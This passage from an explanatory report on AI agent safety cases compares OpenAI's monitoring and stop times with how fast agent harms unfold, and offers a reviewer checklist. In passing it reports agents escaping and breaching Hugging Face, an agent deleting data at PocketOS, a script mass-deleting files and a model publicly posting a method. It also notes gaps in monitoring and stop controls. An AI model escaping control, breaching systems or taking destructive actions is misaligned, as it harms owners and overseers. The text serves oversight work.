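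OpenAI has published several of its own figures for how fast it can notice and stop a problem. Diario TI points out that nobody has independently validated the figures for Control Room.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The July escape | An alert from the new monitoring, in a replay | About 30 minutes |
| The July escape | The breach of Hugging Face | More than 30 hours |
| The September breach | The alert | Within 15 minutes |
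| The September alert | The end of the run | About 2.5 hours |
| An order to Control Room | The last possible output | At most 35 seconds |

The first two rows come from Business Today. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring on, and the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it's one incident, and OpenAI knew what had happened when it built the new system. Live agents might also have behaved differently if an alert had led someone to interfere, which a replay can't test.

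The 35 seconds don't include noticing the problem or deciding what to do. For a stop to prevent a harm, a longer sum has to be small enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

In August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. With Control Room, the sum comes to just over an hour. The July breach took more than 30 hours, so an hour would have been enough. But many of the harms in earlier examples take much less time:

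- The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Even if somebody had given the order at the first instant, 35 seconds would have been nearly four times too long.
- The script that followed the junctions deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. At that rate it deletes about 18,900 in 35 seconds.
- The long-running model's post on GitHub was public at once. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already read it and went on to use the method.

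Control Room might not have stopped the junction script. It cuts off the model's output, but a script that has already started can keep running without it. Somebody would also have to kill the script.

These delays are therefore short enough for monitoring to help with harms that take an agent many steps over several hours, such as breaking into another company. A single deletion, payment or message is over before monitoring can help, so it needs a gate that decides beforehand whether to allow it, or a service that can undo it.

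### Do safety cases only confirm what people believe?

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan shortly after it refuelled in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence's project team and the consultancy QinetiQ had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its part as finished, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent had no classification. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the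 aircraft.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks this is a weakness of the method, not just of one team. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways it is unsafe instead. Her method for this is STPA, which Doshi and colleagues adapted for agents.

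Defeaters are a partial answer, since they give people the task of finding faults and a place to record them. But a team that believes its agent is safe can write weak defeaters and refute them all. The file limit's record would look just as thorough if it left out the pasted command. It helps if someone who didn't build the system writes some of the defeaters, and if a hazard analysis such as STPA is done first, so that the safety case has to address its results.

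Independent review is the other usual safeguard, and the Nimrod safety case had that too. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer needs time, access and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

OpenAI's recent arrangements can be judged on those terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal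 affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

The newsletter welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The objection seems fair, but Apollo will also publish the questions it couldn't assess, which gives readers a list of open doubts from someone outside the company. QinetiQ gave the Nimrod's crews no such list with its approval.

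### A checklist for a reviewer

1. **Look for a harm that leaves the top claim true.** For the file limit, a spoiled file inside D is enough. If the people who rely on the claim would be surprised by your example, the claim needs different wording.
2. **Redo the deduction without the diagram.** Suppose the claim is false and work out which assumption must have failed. If you can't find one, an assumption is missing.
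3. **Speak to each owner.** Ask what they would see if their assumption failed and what they would do next. Some may not know that they own it.
4. **Make an assumption false on purpose.** On a test machine, put a mount inside D or add a tool that isn't in the inventory. Measure how long it takes until somebody responds, and include a night or a weekend.
5. **Compare that time with the fastest harm.** Use the quickest irreversible action the agent can take, and check whether the stop also ends programs that are already running.
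6. **Compare dates.** Any evidence older than the current model, tools or setting needs a reason why it still applies.
7. **Check the indicators that have always been at zero.** Ask for proof that the measurement works, such as the daily refusals on the decoy file.
8. **Look for a common cause.** List what each layer of protection depends on. Two layers that share an administrator password or a log, or that run on the same model, may fail together.
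9. **Read the defeaters that the team accepted.** Find out who accepted each one, and whether that person would bear any of the loss.
10. **Ask what the safety case has changed.** If it has never delayed a release, removed a tool or narrowed a claim, the team may have written it after making up its mind.
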